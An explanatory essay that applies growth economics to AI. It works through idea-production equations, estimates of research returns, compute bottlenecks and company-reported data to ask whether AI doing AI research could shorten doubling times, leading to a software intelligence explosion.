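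The inventions then raise output. Before modern times, higher output mostly led to more people, because better-fed families had more surviving children. The growing population shared the same land, so income per person drifted back towards subsistence, as Thomas Malthus described in 1798.

Kremer's model shows how strong this last step could be. Suppose land accounts for a third of production, which he considers a generous estimate. Output is then A × p^(2/3), where A is the level of technology and p is population, and income per person is A / p^(1/3). If technology improves by 1%, population can grow by about 3% before income per person falls back to its original level. If technology doubles, population can grow eightfold. The larger population then has ideas faster, which speeds up the next improvement in technology.

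Roodman shows that a loop like this rarely produces steady growth. If every input to the economy, including people and technology, grows out of output, then almost always either growth speeds up or the economy shrinks. Economists get constant growth by assuming that some input, usually population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. So he thinks the steady growth of the last two centuries needs more explanation than the acceleration before it.

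Garfinkel thinks the model probably exaggerates how much of premodern growth came from innovation. The model also leaves out institutions, which changed a great deal over the period. But it predicts that the acceleration will eventually end. Population can only grow so fast, however much food there is. Once technology improves faster than population can keep up, income per person rises, and richer people tend to have fewer children.

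Economists have suggested several reasons for the demographic transition, the move from high to low birth rates. When wages rise, especially women's wages, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children. Technology also raises the value of education, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 by the late 2010s. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half.

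This meant that higher output no longer produced more people. In a post for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, Roodman notes that new insights about growing wheat or raising sheep used to increase the population, but over the last century they have mostly raised living standards. Output still affects research in other ways, since a rich country can educate more scientists and buy them better equipment.

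The timing fits quite well, since the shortest doubling of world output ended in 1975, soon after population growth peaked. It isn't proof, because Europe and Japan were also rebuilding and catching up in those years, which made growth unusually fast.

### The idea equation

The economist Charles Jones worked out in the 1990s what happens to growth when output no longer determines the number of people. His idea equation is

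new technology per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and if they partly duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to keep technology growing at the same rate as it advances. Kremer's simplest model assumes that β is 0, so a constant number of people can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever.

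Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

This rate can only stay constant if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting these equal gives

steady growth rate = λn/β

With λ = 1, β = 3 and a research workforce that grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 1% a year and doubles in 70 years. Growth tends to return to this rate after a disturbance. If technology grew by 2% a year for a while, A³ would grow by 6% a year, twice as fast as the workforce, and technology growth would slow back toward 1%.

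Hiring more researchers once therefore doesn't raise growth permanently. Doubling the workforce overnight would double the growth rate at first, but the rate would fall back to 1% as technology advanced. The world would keep the additional technology, but growth would stay higher only if the workforce kept growing faster.

Suppose instead that the workforce stops growing. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to 1/A³. Progress never stops completely, but each time technology doubles, its growth rate falls to an eighth and the next doubling takes eight times as long. If technology was growing by 1% a year when the workforce stopped growing, the next doubling would take about 233 years, compared with 70 at a steady 1%. The one after that would take nearly 1,900 years, and the third about 15,000.

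In the old population loop, a doubling of technology allowed population to grow eightfold, given that land's share of production was a third. If β is 3, research also becomes eight times harder, so the two effects cancel and the doubling time stays the same. If β is 2, research becomes only four times harder, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. In general, the loop accelerates if λ is greater than β times land's share of production.

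The case for a smooth acceleration depends on these numbers. Garfinkel warns that Kremer's model may no longer predict acceleration if one estimates a key parameter from recent data. Roodman, who gives land and other natural resources a share of only a tenth, finds that β would have to reach about 10 to stop the acceleration, and modern data don't suggest a value that high. But nobody has measured β for the ancient world, and it may have been quite different when most inventions came from farmers and craftsmen.

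### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known modern evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing at a constant rate, research productivity would stay the same.

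They measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have paid for. Unlike a headcount, this measure includes equipment and materials. It also partly addresses the concern that firms hire the best people first, because less talented researchers earn less and so count for less.

Computer chips are their main example. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, while research effort by the main chip companies and equipment makers rose by a factor of 18. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. The factor ranges from 8 under a narrow definition of research spending to 26 under a broad one. Intel's spending alone would give 347, but that figure is misleading because Intel was tiny in 1971. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept the factor of 18 in the published version.

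"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compared growth in the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with spending on breeding, bioengineering and crop protection. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year, which halves it every 14 years. The decline was similar for research that reduced deaths from cancer and heart disease. In the paper's data on individual companies, which are less reliable, research productivity fell in more than 85% of cases.

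The figures for the whole US economy are meant to test whether new technologies make up for older ones that run out of easy improvements. Since the 1930s, American research effort has risen by a factor of 23, while the growth of total factor productivity has fallen by a bit less than half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. Other economists had argued that aggregate figures could overstate the decline, because a larger economy has more products and spreads its researchers over all of them. The studies of chips and crops avoid this problem because each follows a single technology.

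Research effort has risen by less than measured if the early figures left out a lot of research, and the figure for American effort excludes work done abroad. Bloom and colleagues argue that the decline in research productivity is too large for these problems to explain away. Halving the growth of research effort, an extreme allowance for duplicated work, would still leave productivity falling.

The main criticism concerns the word "harder". In *Must-Read*, a commentary from the American economics think tank Equitable Growth, the writer finds it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. Chips are now millions of times as dense as in the early 1970s, so doubling their density again adds vastly more transistors than the first doubling did. It is hardly surprising that this takes about 20 times as many researchers. Each researcher now adds far more transistors than before.

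The point about the title is fair, and Bloom and colleagues more or less accept it. They write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be more accurate. But the point doesn't affect the argument about doubling times, because that argument is about exponential growth.

Research difficulty can also be measured per doubling instead of per year. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the last, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2. For the US economy, Roodman reports that the published paper estimates β at 3.1, so each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times the research effort of the one before. Chip research therefore got harder faster than research in general when measured per year, but far more slowly when measured per doubling.

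Part of this gap comes from the units, since doubling the density of chips is a much smaller achievement than doubling the productivity of an economy. The aggregate β also depends on the growth figures. If official statistics have missed 1.1 percentage points of growth a year, as the Boskin commission's figure would suggest, β would fall substantially, to a little under 2, but each doubling would still take nearly four times the effort of the last.

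### Living off a growing workforce

Kremer's estimate from the same equation is much more optimistic. He assumed that productivity grows by 2% a year and population by 1%, and also required his model to match the long historical acceleration. He got λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which means technology in the long run grows twice as fast as the population, whereas with λ = 1 and β = 3.1 it grows only a third as fast as the research workforce.

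| Estimate | Long-run growth if the workforce grows 0.9% a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | 1.8% | 39 years |
| Bloom and colleagues | 0.3% | about 240 years |

The estimates differ so much mainly because Kremer counts everyone as a potential inventor, while Bloom and colleagues count research effort, which has grown by 4.3% a year in the United States since the 1930s. Counting research effort seems better for modern growth. Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per person has grown at a steady rate of about 1.7% a year since 1820. Population growth alone can't explain that, but at least since the 1930s, the much faster growth of the research workforce can.

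But the research workforce can't outgrow the population forever, because the share of people who do research can't exceed 100% and will surely stop rising far below that. The workforce has outgrown the population so far because countries have sent more people to university and moved a larger share of workers into laboratories, and because other countries, such as China, have joined in. The table shows what would happen if the share stopped rising today. If population stopped growing as well, technology would have no steady growth rate on either estimate, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

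Davidson uses the same reasoning to explain why growth accelerated for so long but has not accelerated since about 1880. If ideas get harder to find, the population must grow exponentially just to keep growth steady, so the end of the acceleration is unsurprising. These models still allow very fast growth if higher output again leads to more researchers.

Population growth is now slowing, and even in the United Nations' high projection from 2019 it falls to 0.7% a year by 2100. Roodman summarises the conventional forecast as world economic growth settling at 2.5% a year or less, a doubling time of at least 28 years. That forecast assumes that researchers will still be people, who take decades to raise and train and whose numbers no longer rise with output. A company that could run AI researchers on computer chips could spend its revenue directly on more of them.

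## How AI doing AI research could shorten the doubling time

Ord's example, in which computing speed doubles in two years, then in one, then in six months, simplifies a model from the 1980s. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) began with the price of computing power, which was halving about every four years. He assumed that this pace depends on the number of computer scientists, and that machines with human ability would one day join them. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price would halve every two years.

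The model has two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, with its starting level counted as 1. Then

yearly increase in c = R × x

growth rate of x = 0.173 × c

R is the yearly budget for artificial researchers, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to match the whole human community. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years while c stays at 1. But the budget keeps adding machines, the machines speed up research, and the research makes the next machines cheaper. Once machines do nearly all the research, each doubling of the community takes half as long as the one before, so c reaches infinity in a finite time.

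Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.6 years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. With a budget a hundred times smaller, it would therefore take less than five times as long. He expected ten thousand human-level machines to cost $100 million by about 2025, so spending $10 million a year would give an R of 0.1. He didn't believe growth would actually become infinite, but he thought the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

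The model has no diminishing returns (β is 0 in the idea equation), so the hundredth doubling takes no more research than the first. Real chip research has needed more people for each successive doubling. Faster chips also need new manufacturing equipment and factories, which take years to build. Better software can run on the chips a company already has, so most recent work on AI improving AI is about software.

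### The software loop

"Software" here means everything apart from the chips that makes an AI system better: the model's design, the training method, the training data and the scaffold around the finished model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately.

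Let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research work an AI system does per chip, and let C be the number of chips that run AI researchers. The amount of AI labour is then

L = C × A

Ord puts this into the idea equation, which said that new technology per year is δ × L^λ × A^(1−β). The result is

new technology per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

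growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If the number of chips stays fixed, only the last factor changes. Each doubling of A gives the company twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies research output by 2^λ. It also makes the next doubling harder by a factor of 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Most writers put this in terms of research returns, r = λ/β, the number of times the software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The loop accelerates if r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

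Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the condition with the example of a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The tipping point is when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers also doubles each time.

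This condition is stricter than the one for the old loop between people and ideas, because a doubling of AI efficiency only doubles the number of AI researchers, while in Kremer's model a doubling of technology could support eight times as many people. If AI software had the β of about 3 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy, each doubling would take about four times as long as the last, compared with a little over half as long if it had the β of about 0.2 implied by their chip data.

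The software loop could still be much faster than the old one because its workforce can grow much faster. American research effort has doubled only about every 16 years since the 1930s, but the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run doubles each time the software's efficiency doubles.

### How the doublings would add up

Christiano has informally estimated that AI efficiency doubles about once a year when people do the research, and would double in six months once AI does most of it. He expects each later doubling to be shorter. If the first doubling takes six months, the length of each later one can be calculated by multiplying the length of the one before by 2^(β−λ). The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the number of chips stays constant.

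| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.2 (r = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Third doubling | 4.5 months | 6 months | 7.9 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| First ten doublings together | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

With β at 0.8, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and infinitely many of them would fit into about 46 months. The first ten doublings take nearly three years and make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and the next ten bring another thousandfold gain in less than nine months.

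With β at 1.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. A loop that slows down can still be fast at first. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months. They think this is perhaps similar to the recent yearly improvement in the best AI systems, which came partly from new chips.

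The loop dies out only if the number of chips stays fixed. If the number of chips grows, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/(β − λ) times that of the chips, where the additional chips offset the rising difficulty. With λ at 1 and β at 1.2, efficiency would double five times for every doubling of the chips. With human researchers and the same β, it would double less than once for every doubling of the workforce.

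Christiano's starting value now looks slow. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that efficiency was already doubling about every six months, with people still doing nearly all of the research. They suggest a doubling time of roughly one or two months once AI can do all of it. If the first doubling took one month, every entry in the table would shrink to a sixth of its value, and the infinite series would add up to under eight months instead of 46.

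The first AI systems that can do all of this work may also need a lot of computing power. If such a system needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies will do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to remove this limit soon afterwards, and AI to contribute orders of magnitude more research labour than people do.

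That expectation fits badly with a λ of 1. A hundred times as much labour would then make progress a hundred times as fast, and the doubling time would drop from six months to less than two days. A drop to one or two months implies a λ of about 0.2 to 0.4, or some other limit with the same effect. A low λ also makes the later acceleration gentler. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.24, r is still 1.25, but each doubling takes only 4% less time than the last. If the first doubling took one month, the whole series would take about two years.

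Solomonoff suspected that λ would be high for machines. Two scientists produce about twice as much as one if they work separately and far more if they communicate well, but they can communicate only slowly and mostly in words. The parts of one large machine could share everything at once, so he thought n times the computing capacity would produce much more than n times the research. Nobody has measured this for AIs doing research, and hundreds of copies of the same model might all have the same idea.

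Ord points out that the derivation describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. A stands for how cheaply an AI system does research at a fixed level of ability, so doubling it gives the company more researchers of the same ability. Companies could also use their research to make AI systems more capable, and presumably would if that gave faster progress. He therefore treats the model as something of a lower bound, although it is a lower bound only on what AI labour can do if nothing else holds the research back.

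### Estimates of research returns

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research, because r describes how software responds to research effort, whether people or AI provide it. They need to know how fast some kind of software has improved and how fast the cumulative research effort behind it has grown. If efficiency doubled three times while cumulative effort doubled twice, r is 1.5.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) did this for five kinds of software: computer vision, the chess program Stockfish, game-playing systems that learn from trial and error, programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, and programs for linear programming, a standard method of planning with limited resources. They measured computer vision by the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard, and used the number of researchers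 in the field as a stand-in for effort. They measured the game-playing systems by the amount of data needed for learning. The last column of the table shows what each central estimate would mean for the software loop if λ is 1.

| Software | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | not given | 16% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 6% shorter |
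| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 18% shorter |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 23% shorter |
| Satisfiability | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 39% shorter |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for satisfiability programs lies entirely above 1. Chess has the best data and the lowest estimate. Computer vision is probably the closest of the five to modern AI research. Eth and Davidson report that preliminary work at the research group Epoch AI suggests r is at least as high for language models as for computer vision.

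Even these wide intervals may be too narrow. Erdil and colleagues found a statistically significant link between effort and progress in chess, but they call it weak evidence because they couldn't correct for any effect of progress on effort. For instance, rapid progress may attract researchers to a field.

They also warn against the simplest method, which divides the software's growth rate by the growth rate of effort. In chess, that method probably overestimates r by a lot. It works only if progress has settled at the rate that the growing workforce can sustain, and progress may be much faster than that in a young field that is still finding easy improvements.

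Eth and Davidson apply the simple method to algorithms in general. Each year, the typical algorithm became 28% more efficient and the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, so r would be about 4. They advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt", and it deserves little weight given the method's results for chess.

They then raise the estimates of r from AI research. Better training methods combine with later improvements to the finished model, which might double r. Software research has also given AI systems new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure, which might double it again. These adjustments give a best guess of about 1 to 4. They reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical progress happened while researchers had growing computing power, whereas the software loop has to run on a fixed supply of chips.

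With λ at 1, an r of 0.5 means that each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and an r of 2 means that each takes 29% less time. The range therefore includes both progress that quickly slows down and progress that speeds up sharply. The adjustments are educated guesses, and each could change r by a factor of two. Halving the estimate for computer vision, for example, would lower it from 1.4 to 0.7, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Another problem is that the vision data measure how efficiently researchers can train a system, whereas the size of the AI workforce depends on how efficiently a finished system runs.

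A later estimate is slightly more favourable to acceleration. According to Chan and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed that high after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty about r is substantial.

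An r above 1 also can't last forever. There must be some limit to what software can achieve on a given number of chips, and r falls to 0 at that limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include this limit in a simulation whose main inputs are r, the distance to the limit, the speed-up when AI first takes over the research, and the loss from having many researchers work in parallel.

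Forethought's summary of the paper gives about a 60% chance that the software loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A "year" of progress means a year at the recent pace, which includes gains from additional chips, so the loop would also have to make up for the lack of additional chips.

In the Effective Altruism Forum version, Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in the specific numbers. The most speculative input is the distance to the limit, which comes from interviews in which people guessed how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. After readers objected, one of the two conceded in a LessWrong reply that the uncertainty is much wider than in the simulation, and that very dramatic outcomes are therefore more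 likely than it implies. A wider range should also raise the probability that the limit is close and the loop stops early.

All of these estimates are about a future in which AI can do all the work of AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that today's feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, is still too weak to keep accelerating by itself.

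### Inputs that do not grow with the software

The formula L = C × A assumes that AI can do every research task. If people still have to do tasks that take up a tenth of a researcher's time, and nothing can replace those tasks, AI can make research at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit by separating two effects of better software, which makes AI labour cheaper and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The remaining human tasks soon limit the gains from cheaper labour alone, so a sustained acceleration also requires AI to take over more of those tasks.

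Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies partly avoid the problem by letting a model make many attempts and training it on the ones that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research well, because an AI system can change a training method and measure whether the result improves. It is harder to use in biology, where the check may be a slow laboratory experiment. The software loop might therefore make AI systems very good at AI research before they get good at much else.

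The most serious objection is that experiments need chips. Researchers, whether human or AI, have to train models with a new method to find out whether it works. If a company gets a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, it will have a thousand times as many ideas and the same computing power to test them. Training a new model also takes months, which limits how quickly each generation of AI can help develop the next.

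How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace the L in the idea equation with a measure of research effort that combines labour with computing power for experiments. If the two inputs have equal weight and start at 1, their formula becomes

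research effort = (½ K^s + ½ L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

and K is the computing power for experiments. (At σ = 1, effort is the square root of K × L.) The table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases and K stays the same.

| AI labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, adding labour can at most double research effort, while if σ is 2, the bottleneck slows the growth of research effort but never stops it.

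The condition for acceleration now depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ still only has to be greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight. With equal weights, r has to be above 2, and satisfiability programs are the only software in the earlier table with a central estimate that high. If σ is below 1, the loop can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as the software improves. A fixed team of people could then produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

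With a low σ and β at 0.8, research effort in the worked example would soon reach its ceiling, and each doubling after that would take 74% longer than the last. AI labour would give progress a one-time boost, after which doubling times would lengthen faster than in the table's pessimistic column.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. If σ is 2, a company will use 2% more computing power per researcher when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year.

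The first version of the model gives a σ of 2.58, so labour can easily replace computing power and the software loop could take off. The second version counts experiments instead of computing power. It assumes that a useful experiment must be a certain fraction of the size of the company's largest training runs, so experiments need more computing power as those runs grow. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

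The two results conflict because the price of computing relative to researchers falls in one and rises in the other. In both, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. Computing became cheaper per calculation, so it looks as if the companies were replacing researchers with it. But per large experiment, it became more expensive relative to researchers, because the largest training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. The companies kept buying it anyway, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

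The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. The employee counts include people outside research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest figure is the computing power used for research, which companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Their second version therefore assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that its estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

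The optimistic estimate isn't very firm either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, σ in the first version fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, although they say their checks gave qualitatively similar results. The margin of error is large enough that the true value could be slightly above 1, but even then the loop would be much closer to its limit than the 2.58 estimate suggests.

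Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the objection. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. If a better method lets a laptop train a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, anyone with a laptop can do experiments at that level. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from each result. Some research, such as work on scaffolds, needs little computing power.

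The reply that experiments will need less compute holds only if experiments can stay at the level of GPT-3 while the best models improve. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better software makes the experiment and the largest training run more efficient by the same factor, so a company that uses its gains to train better models can run no more experiments at the new frontier than it could at the old one.

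Researchers may not need experiments anywhere near that size. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, and Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could often skip the large experiments. But Whitfill and Wu show that running experiments at a fixed fraction of full size, even a thousandth, doesn't remove the bottleneck. The company gets a thousand times as many experiments once, and after that the number stops growing. The loop escapes the bottleneck only if AI researchers keep learning to use smaller experiments, going from a thousandth of the full size to a ten-thousandth, then a hundred-thousandth.

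Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, since people can already draw some conclusions from very small models. But they accept that small experiments may show little about how a method works at the largest scale, and they call for more data from the companies. Ho and Whitfill titled their essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. A company could run such a trial by giving some research teams less computing power than others and comparing their progress.

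## How fast AI improves now, and how much of that AI causes

No company has published a trial of that kind, so the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from the pace of progress and from what companies disclose about their work. Growing budgets for chips and staff can explain most of the progress up to 2025. Since late 2025, though, Anthropic's models seem to have improved about twice as fast as before, and outside investigators think AI probably caused most of the speedup.

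### The current rates

| Quantity | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI can finish | about 8 times | about 4 months |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | about 14 points | depends on the scale |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 times | about 8 months |
| Stock of AI chips | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Staff of leading AI companies, 2023 to 2025 | 2 to 3 times | 8 to 12 months |
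| AI work of a fixed quality that a dollar buys, 2022 to 2024 | about 19 times | about 3 months |

The first row comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks. An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time of this horizon at roughly four months, down from seven. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. Those three models give a doubling time of under three months in the first year and four months in the second, so the estimate depends a lot on which models one compares. The test can also no longer measure the best models precisely, so METR could only say that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026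 model, managed at least 16 hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into one number. Epoch AI, which publishes it, put the rise in the best score at about 14 points a year in September 2026. More computing power accounts for much of this. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points. Training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, which is worth 9 or 10 points, and a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth another 7. The two add up to slightly more than the observed rise, and more than half of the total comes from computing power that companies bought. (The data on training runs since 2024 are thin.)

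Growth in algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of these rates. Efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. Estimates for newer models range from a 2.5-fold gain a year, which is a doubling about every nine months, to a tenfold gain, which is a doubling in under four months. The low estimate covers only pretraining, while the high one covers the whole process of making a model.

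The price of a fixed capability has fallen even faster, although the best-known figures are now old. Stanford University's AI Index (2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on a broad test of knowledge. It fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Prices can fall without any progress in the best models, because chips get cheaper, sellers accept lower profits, or someone trains a small model on the output of a large one.

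People could have produced most of this progress without help from AI. Companies pay for the growth in chips and staff largely with investors' money. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort, which includes both researchers and the computing power for their experiments, tripled each year. Efficiency also tripled each year, which is what one would expect with research returns of 1 if AI contributed nothing.

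An acceleration in these measures also does not show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Human researchers developed that method, and the first such models came out before AI agents could do much research.

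### Why these rates do not give a speed-up

A doubled AI time horizon is very different from a doubled economic output, so we can learn little about how fast AI improves relative to world economic growth by comparing their doubling times. The economy's doubling time of twenty years is 60 times the four-month doubling time of AI's time horizon.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure how long a machine runs before it breaks down. How much more useful a system becomes when its horizon doubles depends on the tasks people have for it. Suppose a system makes mistakes at a constant rate and its horizon doubles from ten hours to twenty. Its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 93% to 97%, so a company that gives it only those tasks gets about 3.5% more finished work. On forty-hour tasks, its success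 rate rises from 6% to 25%, so a company that gives it only those gets four times as much finished work as before.

Even an infinite horizon would only mean the system did the kinds of tasks in METR's test with perfect reliability. It might still be bad at learning new things or having original ideas.

The choice of scale is a second problem, as it was for chess programs, whose progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in the odds of winning. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and at 14 points a year the index would take more than ten years to double from there. Cunningham and colleagues instead define capability as the exponential of the index, which suits their equations and makes capability double every 18 days. Their conclusions don't depend on the choice of scale, but a speed-up calculated from either doubling time would depend on it.

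It makes more sense to compare AI progress with its own past, by estimating how long the old trend would have taken to produce the latest year's gains. This estimate depends on an assumption about how the old trend would have continued. If it was a straight line on the index, a slope twice as steep means that one year now brings as much progress as two years did before. If it was already curving upwards, some of the apparent acceleration would have happened anyway.

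### What companies say about AI's share of the work

Most of the evidence on AI's own contribution is self-reported, and Anthropic has published the most. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

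Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to the share of code that AI writes, because engineers still spend time deciding what to build and checking the results. Some of the additional code would not have been worth a person's time. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years, but no engineer would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic did not save four years of work.

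In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi passes on Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. The last tasks to be automated will probably be the ones AI does worst, so the fast rise to 26% isn't much evidence of how long the rest will take.

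Some of Anthropic's tests are closer to research. It gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

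Anthropic also tested research judgement by asking Claude what it would do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. The test shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a person's, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher did badly.

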